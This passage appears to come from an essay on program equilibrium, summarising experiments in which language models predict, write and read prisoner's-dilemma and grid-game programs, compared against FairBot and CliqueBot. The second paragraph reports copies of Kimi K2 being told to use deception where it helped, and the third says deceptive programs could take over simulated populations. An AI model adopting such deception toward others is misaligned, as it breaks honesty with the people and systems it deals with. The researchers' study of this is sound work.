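Language models offer another way to use an opponent's source code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. For each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with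 a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Models did worse on programs that use randomness.

In a second experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program. The researchers told some copies simply to maximize their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to use deception where it helped. The two programs played ten rounds, and each received its opponent's current code and could analyze it during play. The copies then saw each other's code and wrote new programs. Each run repeated this cycle ten times, and each pairing had ten runs.

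The programs did this most in the first cycle. Later programs relied more on the history of moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and were often variants of tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate populations, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximizers took over from every starting point.

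A smaller experiment came closer to testing whether programs can recognise a cooperative program that isn't an exact copy. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with opponents whose code looked similar. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. These results are encouraging compared with CliqueBot. But the programs could also see past moves, and their instructions suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, so the figures don't separate the effect of reading code from that of ordinary reciprocity.

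Lin and colleagues had o4-mini read an opponent's program and repeatedly revise its own program, using the scores and any error messages as feedback. In three small games where both players receive the same payoff, the programs quickly found the best joint outcome. In a harder task, where two players have to collect food together on a grid, results varied widely from one revision to the next. None of the four tasks was a prisoner's dilemma, so the players had no reason to exploit each other.

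None of the programs in these experiments searched for proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner state that they used no formal verification, and Lin and colleagues deliberately replaced proof with a model's reading of the code. A model's prediction can be wrong, so a program that relies on one when it cooperates loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. The prisoner's dilemma experiments also used repeated games, in which a player can punish defection in a later round. They therefore don't test whether programs written by language models would cooperate in the one-shot game, where FairBot bases its decision only on the proof.
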